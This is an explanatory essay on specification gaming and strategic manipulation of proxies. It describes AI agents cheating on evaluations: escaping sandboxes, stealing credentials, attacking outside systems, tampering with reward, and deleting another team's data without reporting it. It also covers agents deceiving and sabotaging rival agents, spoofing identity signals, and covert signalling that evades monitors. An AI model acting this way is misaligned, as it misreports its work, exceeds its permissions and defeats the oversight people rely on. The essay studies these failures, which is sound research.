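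The model learned to cheat in training and behaved much worse in later tests. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack there. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. An earlier Anthropic experiment gave a model hints about manipulating rewards before training it in real programming environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that such training can lead to deception and sabotage.

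Qi and colleagues' model appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader or no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current episode. In their commentary, they warn that it would be very hard to tell from normal alignment tests that anything was wrong with the model.

Here too, the presence of a grader often coincided with an opportunity to gain from misbehaviour. To separate the two, a tester could keep the task, tools and permissions fixed and vary only whether the prompt mentions grading. A large difference in behaviour would show that the agent responds to the cue itself. An agent like Qi and colleagues' could look safe if it were tested only without a grader.

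The researchers selected the 80 environments because they were hackable, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. They tentatively conclude that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent cybersecurity incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried to hack the AI company Hugging Face to get the solution to a benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

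### Whether agents know they are missing the target

An agent might cheat because it has misunderstood the task, because it learned the habit in training, or because it recognises what the developer wants but pursues a high score anyway. Clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding but may do little about the other two causes.

Agents do sometimes misunderstand the task. In a gridworld game that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward by walking into the tile that interrupts it. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. The mistake made the agent look safe, but in another game a mistake could just as easily look like cheating. Telling a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that the aim of Boat Race was to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22. The sharp drop in GPT-5's cheating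 under the strict LiveCodeBench prompt also fits this explanation.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their behaviour after they had tried to cheat. The models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted it, they often said it was allowed. AISI says this could reflect genuine misunderstanding. It could also be an excuse, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

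Clear instructions have sometimes failed to reduce cheating, which makes the cheating harder to explain as misunderstanding. METR ran o3 20 times with each of several prompts on a task where it often cheated. According to MIRI's copy of the results, o3 cheated in 16 runs (80%) with the original prompt and 19 (95%) when METR added a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the results show no benefit from the request but don't establish that it did harm. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

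If cheating is a learned habit, agents should sometimes try it even where it cannot work. METR saw this in a programming task where o3 often wrongly assumed that the files contained the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted these attempts as cheating because o3 might have learned the behaviour by cheating in training.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes training a model to sort lists, with a shortcut that earned reward on some prompts but not on others. In one version, the researchers removed an instruction that had marked the prompts where the shortcut couldn't work. Those prompts then differed from the rest only in that their lists began with the largest number. The model tried the shortcut on every prompt and never learned to sort.

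A model trained to cheat on one kind of task can also cheat more on others. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models were trained to cheat on tasks where it would do minor harm, their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. In a separate experiment, training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of successful cheating that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably made the habit easier to transfer.

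Some models seem less prone to this kind of cheating. EleutherAI, a research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to train models to cheat with reinforcement learning. *Investigating reward hacking*, from EleutherAI, suggests that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating from one coding problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily when the researchers trained them on examples of cheating.

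The evidence that models knowingly choose to cheat comes mainly from what they write. After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions matched what users wanted. METR concludes that o3 often knew it was cheating. But an answer given afterwards shows only that the model can recognise the cheat when asked, not that this knowledge played any part in the decision.

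Text that a model writes before it acts is better evidence. METR built a classifier to detect cheating in a model's chain of thought, the text it produces before answering. OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and returned the 15 highest-scoring cases, plus 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged texts contained reasoning about how to cheat, much like the explanations o3 gave in its output. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* reports that agents often say they are taking a dishonest route to avoid failing. In one of Qi and colleagues' simulations, the model attacked an outside organisation's systems even after describing them as real.

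Chains of thought are still an imperfect guide. Models may have learned to write such text even though it doesn't cause what they do next, and AISI warns that reading it is a limited way to detect cheating. METR notes that a model might accept that cheating is wrong in general but treat an evaluation as a game where finding loopholes is part of the challenge.

The three explanations can apply to different cases, and two can apply to the same case. Training could produce a habit of looking for whatever will satisfy the grader, and a capable model could then use its knowledge of the developer's intentions to do so. Qi and colleagues' model fits this description. A crude habit would have appeared with or without a grader, and a simple misunderstanding wouldn't explain why the model considered, in its chain of thought, how to satisfy one. Misunderstanding explains some cases involving o3 and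 similar models, but clearly not all. Whether the rest involve knowledge in a fuller sense remains open, because nobody has shown that removing a model's recognition of the cheat would change its behavior.

If an agent stops cheating when designers clarify its instructions, the instructions were probably at fault. If it still cheats where cheating cannot raise its score, designers should look for a habit learned in training.

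### What the low rates of late 2026 show

The newest models cheat far less on at least one demanding benchmark, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and the score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

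| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's page gives the figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the Claude figures, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives those for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan (2026) funds its public tests itself and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, though it also does private evaluations for AI laboratories.

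An average over 25 scenarios can hide a weakness in one of them. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. A developer whose product resembles the one bad scenario needs the rate for each scenario.

Gray Swan says the target rate for cheating is very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If an agent had 100 opportunities in a day and cheated independently on 0.8% of them, the probability of it cheating at least once would be 55%. At a rate of 4.1%, the probability would be over 98%.

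These rates are nearly 100 times lower than GPT-5's 76% on ImpossibleBench, but the tests differ too much to show that cheating has fallen by that factor. ImpossibleBench contains only tasks with no honest way to pass, and Gray Swan's test covers different behaviour. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and filed no report.

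Comparisons within Gray Swan's test are fairer, and they suggest progress. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, against 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, though the two models may differ in more than their generation. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so the low scores are unlikely to come from memorised answers. Developers can still train their models to avoid the general kinds of shortcut in such a test, which is a real improvement but may not extend to kinds that nobody has listed.

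The measured rate of cheating is a proxy for the true rate. Suppose an agent cheats in 8% of runs, half of them by methods a monitor recognises, so the measured rate is 4%. If the developer trains the agent until the monitor finds nothing, the measured rate falls to zero, but the agent still cheats in 4% of runs. The true rate could be higher if the agent switches to methods the monitor doesn't recognise. METR warned in 2025 that penalising detected cheating could have this effect, and said that the disappearance of blatant cases would be a reason to check more carefully.

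The share of cheating that a monitor detects depends on the task. Language-model monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on Zhong and colleagues' LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found that a language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that adding tests the agent couldn't see did little to improve detection.

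METR compared its two detection methods on one set of runs by an older Claude model. It found three cases of cheating by checking unusually high scores and four by using the monitor. Two of the cases were the same, so it found five in total. If the methods missed cases independently, the usual estimate of the true total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, so both methods would have missed one case. But both may well tend to miss the same subtle cases, in which case the true number would be higher.

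Other evaluations from 2026 are less encouraging than Gray Swan's. Every leading model that AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat, and The Decoder notes that the reported rates are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. One model, working on a misconfigured task that had no solution, ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no relation between capability and cheating, and that AISI's researchers think how often models cheat depends on training and alignment techniques. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models in their test cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. If training is the main cause, better training could reduce cheating even as models become more capable.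 But if models cheated just as often and more skilfully, they would be harder to catch.

Tests can also miss serious problems they weren't designed to find. Anthropic wrote in an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for those behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and reports an improvement, which it attributes to updated training environments. Similarly, Anthropic had reported substantial progress on earlier tests involving blackmail, but a post on its Alignment Science blog describes a broader search of simulated workplaces that found agents altering records and hiding a code change.

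*GPT-6 Astra the system card, alignment and what comes next* quotes an exchange in which an OpenAI employee agreed that low rates of cheating are not the same as alignment, but maintained that GPT-6 Astra was in some real sense more aligned than its predecessor, Sol. Both claims are reasonable. The evidence indicates that some developers' models now cheat less in familiar ways, but it doesn't yet show how those models behave when they have an unfamiliar opportunity to cheat.

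*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, August 2026) could help to answer that question. It plants detectable shortcuts in realistic coding and command-line tasks, so that a program can identify cheating without a judge. The experiment varies how much the prompt tells the agent about the planted shortcut. If warnings work only when they describe the particular shortcut, developers can't count on them to prevent exploits that nobody has thought of.

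## Opponents who fake or hide the signal

Suppose the strangers in the 1,000-room building learn that the patrol uses locks to decide which rooms to check, and they start locking only 10% of their doors instead of 90%. The residents carry on as before. There are now 10 strangers behind the 190 locked doors and 90 behind the 810 unlocked ones. The signal has reversed, since about 5% of locked doors have a stranger behind them, compared with about 11% of unlocked doors. A patrol that checks all 190 locked rooms finds 10 strangers, while checking 190 rooms at random would find 19 on average.

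A larger sample from the original building would not have prevented this. The table was accurate, and the strangers changed their habits because of the rule. The designer also needed to know how much a stranger loses by leaving the door open.

### What a lock is worth if strangers can leave it open

Suppose a stranger loses 10 units if the patrol checks the room, and 3 units by leaving the door open, because anyone can then walk in. Let p_locked be the chance that the patrol checks a given locked room and p_open the chance that it checks a given unlocked one. A stranger who locks the door expects to lose 10 × p_locked. One who leaves it open expects to lose 10 × p_open + 3. Strangers therefore keep locking as long as

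p_locked − p_open ≤ 3/10 = 0.3

The patrol has time for 270 checks. If the strangers lock as they did originally, the building has 270 locked rooms and 730 unlocked ones, so

270 × p_locked + 730 × p_open = 270

With a gap of 0.3, the patrol checks 48.9% of the locked rooms and 18.9% of the unlocked ones. It finds about 46 strangers, 44 of them behind locked doors. At a gap of exactly 0.3, strangers have no reason to prefer either choice, so a careful patrol would use 0.29, which reduces the number of strangers it finds each night by less than one.

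The table compares this policy with the alternatives. As before, the last column counts a disturbed resident as harm d and a missed stranger as harm 10d.

| How the patrol uses 270 checks | What strangers do | Strangers found | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every locked door | Lock as before, until they notice | 90 | 280d |
| Every locked door, then unlocked doors at random | All leave their doors open | 11 | 1,149d |
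| Doors at random | Lock as before | 27 | 973d |
| 48.9% of locked and 18.9% of unlocked doors | Lock as before | 46 | 765d |

In the second row, all 180 locked doors belong to residents, and the 90 remaining checks find about 11 of the 100 strangers behind the 820 unlocked doors. The patrol now does more harm than the 1,000d it would do by staying at the desk.

If g is the largest gap that strangers tolerate, the number the patrol can find is 27 + 63g. When strangers lose nothing by leaving the door open, g is zero and the lock is useless. When they lose 9 units, g is 0.9 and the patrol finds about 84. Two signals with identical tables can therefore differ greatly in value, depending on how much opponents lose by faking them.

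The calculation assumes that every stranger would lose the same amounts and knows how often the patrol checks each kind of door. Real strangers would differ, and someone who loses 40 units from a check would tolerate a gap of only 0.075 between the check rates. The people with the most to hide would therefore be the first to leave their doors open.

### Why the patrol has to commit

The policy that finds 46 strangers is hard to stick to. While strangers keep locking their doors, a check finds a stranger 33% of the time at a locked door and 1.4% of the time at an unlocked one. So until the strangers noticed, the patrol could find more of them every night by moving its checks to the locked doors.

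A designer might instead retrain the patrol whenever behaviour changes. Once all the strangers leave their doors unlocked, the retrained patrol checks only unlocked doors and finds 33 strangers. Locked doors are then safe, so the strangers lock them again, and the patrol has to go back to checking locked doors. The only point at which neither side gains by changing is when strangers lock 20% of their doors, as residents do. A lock then doesn't help the patrol tell strangers from residents, so it finds 27 strangers, the same as by checking at random. Committing to a fixed gap finds about 19 more strangers a night than this.

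Computer scientists study such problems under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change their features, but incurs a penalty for doing so. Jury wants its decisions to be correct for Contestant's original features. This is a Stackelberg game because Jury commits first and Contestant then responds.

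"Strategic Classification" opens with the example of the number of books in a child's home, which correlates with success at school. Parents who know that a school counts books can fill an attic with unread ones. In the paper's game, moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 units to Contestant, the player being classified, who will therefore give up anything less than 2 units to get in.

Suppose children from homes with at least 51 books do well, and each extra book costs 0.1 units. A family will buy up to 19 books. If the school requires 51, it admits children whose homes originally had as few as 32. If it requires 70, only families that started with at least 51 will reach the threshold, so every decision is correct. But families that started with 51 to 69 books have to buy books nobody will read in order to qualify, and Jury's score does not include that expense.

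Raising the bar works here because the price of a book is the same for everyone. Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule whenever the cost of moving from features x to features y has the *separable* form

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

where c₁ and c₂ can be any functions. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

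"Strategic Classification" tests its approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message but can't remove a link to malware without defeating the message's purpose. The paper's classifier outperformed a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the estimates of how hard it was for spammers to change their messages were well off.

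### Giving less weight to data that people can change

Raising the bar is not enough when some people are better at gaming than others. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write a person's observed behaviour as

x = η + mβγ

Here η is what the person would do naturally, which the designer wants to know. The person's gaming ability is γ, and m describes how easily anyone can change the behaviour. The designer's decision is βx + β₀, where x is the observed behaviour and β is its weight. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the designer could cancel the shift caused by gaming by adjusting β₀. Since people differ, a high x can come from a high η or a high γ, and a larger β makes the two harder to tell apart.

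In their example, the best-fitting weight is 1 before anyone games the signal. A designer who keeps re-estimating the weight as people respond might settle at 0.7, where the new estimate matches the weight already in use. Frankel and Kartik prove that the designer should commit to a lower weight, say 0.6. People then game less, and the best-fitting weight rises to about 0.75. The designer has to stay at 0.6 and leave useful information unused, because raising the weight would bring the gaming back.

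The gain is easy to calculate if natural behaviour and gaming ability are unrelated. The figures below assume the amount of gaming that makes the weight settle at 0.7, and show average squared error relative to the error from ignoring the data.

| Weight on the data | Error once people respond |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.87 |

Reducing the weight from 0.7 to 0.6 makes the data more informative, which lowers the error from 0.30 to 0.24. Using that data too cautiously then adds back 0.03. Most of the improvement in this example comes simply from re-estimating, whereas re-estimation did not help the patrol.

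Commitment also requires some freedom from competition. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underuses credit data will lose out to banks that use it fully, so improving decisions across a whole market might take government intervention.

A signal can remain informative even when people game it. In a classic signalling model, the people the designer wants to select can produce the signal more easily than others can, so the designer can tell everyone apart even though they are all trying to look good. A patrol could use this by checking for something that residents can show easily and strangers can't, such as a key to the building's post boxes.

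### A field experiment in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya use apps that set credit limits based on how people use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise the limit. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built an app that imitates these apps but pays rewards instead of making loans. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports 1,557 participants.

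The experiment first measured what it costs people to change each habit. In some weeks, as a baseline, the app paid nothing for changes in behaviour. In others it rewarded one randomly chosen habit, for example with 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers assumed that changing a habit by an amount Δ costs ½cΔ², so a person paid β per unit will change the habit by β/c. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate c at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, with rewards in US cents. A reward of one cent each should therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls.

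Gaming ability also varied between people. By the 2025 estimates, someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

The researchers then trained two kinds of rule to guess characteristics such as income. They trained the standard rule as if people would keep using their phones as before. They trained the other, which they call strategy-robust, to allow for the changes in phone use that the rule itself would cause. In the final rules for income, the standard rule subtracted 0.50 shillings for each text sent, and the robust rule only 0.10. The amounts added for each call made differed much less, at 0.66 shillings in the standard rule and 0.53 in the robust one, because calls are harder to fake.

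In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. It randomly assigned each participant a standard or a robust rule, and randomly selected who would see the formula. Those who saw it also got a calculator that showed how much they would earn with different habits.

Revealing the formula lowered the performance of the standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and that of the robust rules by 9.3% (standard error 4.2). In the 2020 version, the robust rules' loss was about 8%, so the result held up as the analysis changed.

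The robust rule for income is almost as accurate as the standard rule when nobody games it. In the researchers' fitted model, its typical error is $3.58 if the rule stays secret, compared with $3.57 for the standard rule. If the rule is public, the typical error is $3.59 for the robust rule and $3.88 for the standard one.

Keeping the formula secret confused people. When they couldn't see it, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could. But participants had little time to experiment, and borrowers who share tips for years would probably learn more. Hardt and colleagues also warn that rules leak, and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

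The experiment has other limits. Phone habits explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so even the better rule predicted income poorly. The researchers also restricted each rule to three habits so that participants could follow it. A lender with a thousand inputs would have many more costs to estimate.

Estimating those costs may not always require an experiment. A survey in the appendix asked people how they would respond to hypothetical rewards. For income, a rule based on their answers had a predicted error of $3.64 when made public, achieving most of the improvement. For intelligence, it did no better than the standard rule.

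A simulation in the 2020 version, in which one habit was highly predictive and easy to fake, shows how badly repeated retraining can go. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.27 before people responded and 3,961 afterwards. Retraining on all the accumulated data brought this down to 626 after one round, 8.4 after two and 1.96 after a thousand. The robust rule achieved 1.94 immediately. When its estimates of how hard habits are to fake were off by a factor of two, its error was 10.8, but two rounds of retraining cut that to 2.5. Retraining on only the latest round never settled and kept alternating between high and low weights on the easily faked habit, much as the patrol swings between locked and unlocked doors.

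All these methods treat the cost of faking as fixed. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) considers how today's rule might change the future cost of faking. For instance, strangers who leave their doors open might buy a small safe for their valuables, after which an open door costs them 1 unit instead of 3. The largest gap they tolerate then falls to 0.1, and the patrol can find only 33 of them. The paper has the designer anticipate such changes when choosing the first rule.

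### Telling friends from strangers in tournaments

An agent may need to recognise friends rather than detect strangers. *Evolution of cooperation with strangers* describes a computer model in which agents display symbols and learn which ones go with trustworthiness. They play one-off prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When agents can refuse to play, cooperative agents evolve. However, agents can also gain by copying any symbol that earns cooperation.

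A 2004 tournament marked the twentieth anniversary of political scientist Robert Axelrod's contests, in which programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against each other. A team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that opened each match with an agreed sequence of five to ten moves. When two of them recognised each other, one cooperated for the rest of the match while the other defected and collected the highest possible score. Against outsiders, the cooperating programs kept defecting to hold down their opponents' scores. Southampton programs took the first three places, and many of their teammates finished near the bottom.

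The opening moves signalled a hidden category, membership of the team. A longer sequence makes accidental matches rarer. An outsider choosing between two moves at random would reproduce a five-move sequence in one of every 32 games on average, and a ten-move sequence in one of every 1,024. But an imitator who knew the sequence could have played it, whatever its length, and then defected against every program that offered to sacrifice itself.

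The Southampton result is also specification gaming if the organisers wanted to find the best individual strategy. The ranking scored each program separately, and the team maximised its best score by sacrificing the scores of its other programs.

*The Darwin Game* (2020), a contest on the forum LessWrong, attracted an imitator. On each turn, two programs each chose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers totaled 5 or less, each program scored its own number. Otherwise, neither scored. Programs with higher scores got more copies in the next round. Two copies of the same program automatically shared the maximum of 5 points, and any program could read its opponent's source code.

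Several players formed a clique and built their programs from a shared template. Each program compared its opponent's code with the template and cooperated if the two matched. The programs were supposed to do this until round 90, after which each member could follow its own plan. The signal was text that looked like the template, and the hidden category was programs that would run the shared instructions.

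One member, known as Multicore, joined intending to betray the others. After more than eight hours of searching, Multicore found a rare character that the clique's checking routine treated as the end of a line but the programming language Python did not. With this character in place, the shared instructions passed the check, but Python treated them as one long comment and ran only Multicore's own code. Multicore's imitator could then cooperate with the clique while exploiting simpler programs outside it.

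Multicore estimated a 50% chance of winning. Another player simulated a small version of the tournament with eight programs. The imitator was one of three that survived, in roughly equal numbers, so betrayal was useful there but did not decide the outcome.

The clique's organiser had tried to test members' loyalty by deliberately leaving an obvious flaw in the template, planning to rely on anyone who reported it. Only one member did. The organiser did not fully trust that member, who had earlier asked for code that was easier to simulate. That request turned out to be honest. Multicore had helped with other parts of the code and deliberately said nothing about security. Helpfulness was a poor signal of loyalty because a traitor could provide it with little effort.

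### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

An opponent can also exploit a signal that nobody had noticed. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The attacker was not a strong player by ordinary standards. In its most effective attack, it drew KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones. KataGo treated the ring as safe until the attacker had surrounded it and was about to capture it, when it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

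The hidden category here is whether a group of stones can survive. KataGo learned to estimate this by playing against itself, and its estimates were excellent for positions that strong players create. Strong players rarely build such rings, so self-play did little to train KataGo to judge them correctly. This resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, except that an opponent looks for the unusual case.

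Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024. In each case, they trained a new attacker against the defended program.

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences worked well against the old attackers. Most of the new attacks still used rings of stones, so the defended programs had learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general. Defenders should therefore test a new defence against an attacker who has had time to study it. Go is a favourable case for the defender, because the rules are fixed and a program can check who won.

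### Language-model agents that meet one another

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in February 2026 when twenty researchers tried to break language-model agents that had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also talk to it. One agent accepted a changed display name as proof that someone was its owner.

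On Discord, the chat service they used, anyone can change their display name in seconds. In terms of the patrol calculation, the signal takes almost no effort to fake, so an agent should ignore display names when deciding whom to obey. Discord also gives every account a number that its user can't change, which is much better evidence, though it still fails if someone steals the account.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they happen. They also went against advice from the developers of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, to keep untrusted people away from the agents' chat channels. But an agent that answers email or works in a shared channel will often meet strangers, and some of them will have a reason to claim authority.

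Agents can also fake signals for each other. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model each had instructions to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Over four hours, the agents came to treat each other as saboteurs, and many disabled rival accounts or wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs.

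An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 planned to get past one of these scripts by making its own Rust program identify itself as TypeScript, so that the TypeScript agent's script would mistake it for the program the script was meant to protect. Another agent, running Opus 4.8, gave its script a random, harmless-looking name so that rivals searching for the old name would not find it. Both scripts relied on labels that the programs' authors could set freely. The agents had incompatible instructions and the means to interfere with each other, but nobody had told them to deceive each other.

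Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out and later reversed the lockout.

Several Mythos 5 groups settled the dispute with a contest over which language performed best. The Rust agent proposed objective measurements, while acknowledging in its reasoning that Rust would probably win. It also looked for measures that would appear neutral to the others, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

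One agent proposed speed as a proxy for which version the program's users would want, knowing that speed favoured its own side. The advantage came from the choice of measurements, so no agent needed to falsify one. Still, a contest was far less destructive than the alternatives. A person reviewing the outcome would have to check who chose the criteria as well as whether the winner met them.

Other evidence can expose a false signal if the opponent doesn't control all of it. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the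 time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

This cross-checking works only if the honest scouts are independent of the liar, because two scouts that told the same lie would seem to confirm each other. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) tested whether two agents with a hidden shared purpose could recognise each other through vague remarks in a channel that colleagues and a monitor could also read. In groups of three, Gemini 2.5 Pro agents with no guidance on how to signal succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded without guidance, but both sometimes did with it.

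Monitors that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary agents caught between 17% and 45% of the successful Gemini pairs across the group sizes tested. Vague remarks help hidden partners because a listener looking for a partner needs less evidence to respond than a monitor needs to flag someone. A monitor that flagged agents on less evidence would catch more pairs but also flag more innocent agents, and in a large group with few hidden partners, most of the agents it flagged could be innocent. The locked-door table shows the same base-rate problem, but here the partners can also change how they talk once they know what the monitor looks for.

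## Agents competing for the same score

A rival can make a proxy do more damage without faking or hiding any signal, simply by scoring higher.

Suppose a manager runs two buildings like the 1,000-room one, each with its own patrol agent. Every month the manager gives a contract to whichever agent has checked more locked rooms, and tosses a coin if they tie. The front desk can say who is behind any locked door. A careful agent asks the desk and skips the residents, so it checks only the 90 locked rooms that hold strangers. A careless agent knocks on all 270 locked doors. Both miss the 10 strangers behind unlocked doors. If a missed stranger counts as 10d of harm and a disturbed resident as d, the careful agent does 100d of harm a night and the careless one does 280d.

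| First agent | Second agent | First agent's chance of the contract | Harm in both buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50% | 200d |
| Careful | Careless | 0% | 380d |
| Careless | Careful | 100% | 380d |
| Careless | Careless | 50% | 560d |

The first agent gains 50 percentage points by being careless, whatever the second agent does. If both are careless, each is back at 50% and the harm nearly triples.

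An agent that cared about the residents might stay careful. If it values the contract at V and counts all the harm in its own building, becoming careless gains it V/2 but adds 180d of harm, so it switches only if V is more than 360d. But careless agents can take over even if no agent changes its behaviour. Suppose the manager has 16 buildings, one of them with a careless agent, and each month replaces the lower-scoring half of the agents with copies of the higher-scoring half. The number of careless agents doubles every month, and after four months all 16 are careless. A manager who watched only the score would see the average rise from 101 rooms to 270, but not the rise in average harm from 111d to 280d.

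Rivalry also makes restraint riskier. A developer working alone can stop training early, as Karwowski and colleagues recommend, and accept a lower proxy score. If a competitor keeps training, the developer that stops early may lose. That risk depends on the score ranking the agents against each other. If the manager renewed every agent that checked at least 90 locked rooms, the careful agent would keep its job. The risk also depends on care lowering the score. If the score counted strangers found, the two agents would tie.

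### Failures that need no enemy

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) sorts the ways agents can spoil each other's results into five kinds. Two of them, accidental steering and coordination failure, can occur without any agent trying to harm another.

In *accidental steering*, several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate. One of Manheim's toy models gives each agent i its own quantity xᵢ to increase. The goal depends on the total:

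G = a + Σxᵢ if the total is at most T, and G = a − Σxᵢ if it is larger

Suppose ten fishing fleets share a stock that collapses when the total catch exceeds T = 100. If each fleet catches 10, the goal's value is a + 100. If each catches 11, the value drops to a − 110. No fleet can see the danger in its own figures, because catching one more unit looks like a small change.

In Manheim's real example, two simple pricing programs drove the price of a biology book on Amazon up to tens of millions of dollars. Each program based its price on the other's, in effect treating that price as a signal of what the book was worth. Suppose, using invented multipliers, that one program charges 1.3 times its rival's price and the rival charges 0.99 times the first one's. The price then rises by about 29% a round, and a $50 book passes $10 million after 49 rounds.

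In *coordination failure*, agents with compatible goals waste resources by interfering with each other. Suppose two research teams have 100 units of resources each and divide a shared laboratory in proportion to their bids. If each bids 10, each gets half the laboratory and has 90 units left for research. If each bids 50, each still gets half but has only 50 units left.

Manheim's remaining kinds are adversarial optimisation, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option. In these, an opponent exploits a victim's model, its data or the system it runs on. Strangers do this when they leave their doors open to mislead the patrol.

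The patrol contest is closest to Manheim's category of accidental steering. He includes in it Smaldino and McElreath's work on academics who find new ways to weaken statistical rigour, and Braganza's model of agents that compete on a metric while sharing a social goal. However, Manheim counts something as a multi-agent failure only when an agent's behaviour damages its own outcome. When both patrol agents become careless, the residents are harmed, but agents whose only goal is the contract lose nothing.

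In 2018 Manheim described the failures seen until then as minimally disruptive, but that is no longer true. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* lists a coordinated attack by OpenAI agents on another company among three prominent recent cases. It concludes that safety properties often do not carry over from single agents to groups.

### Training models to win an audience

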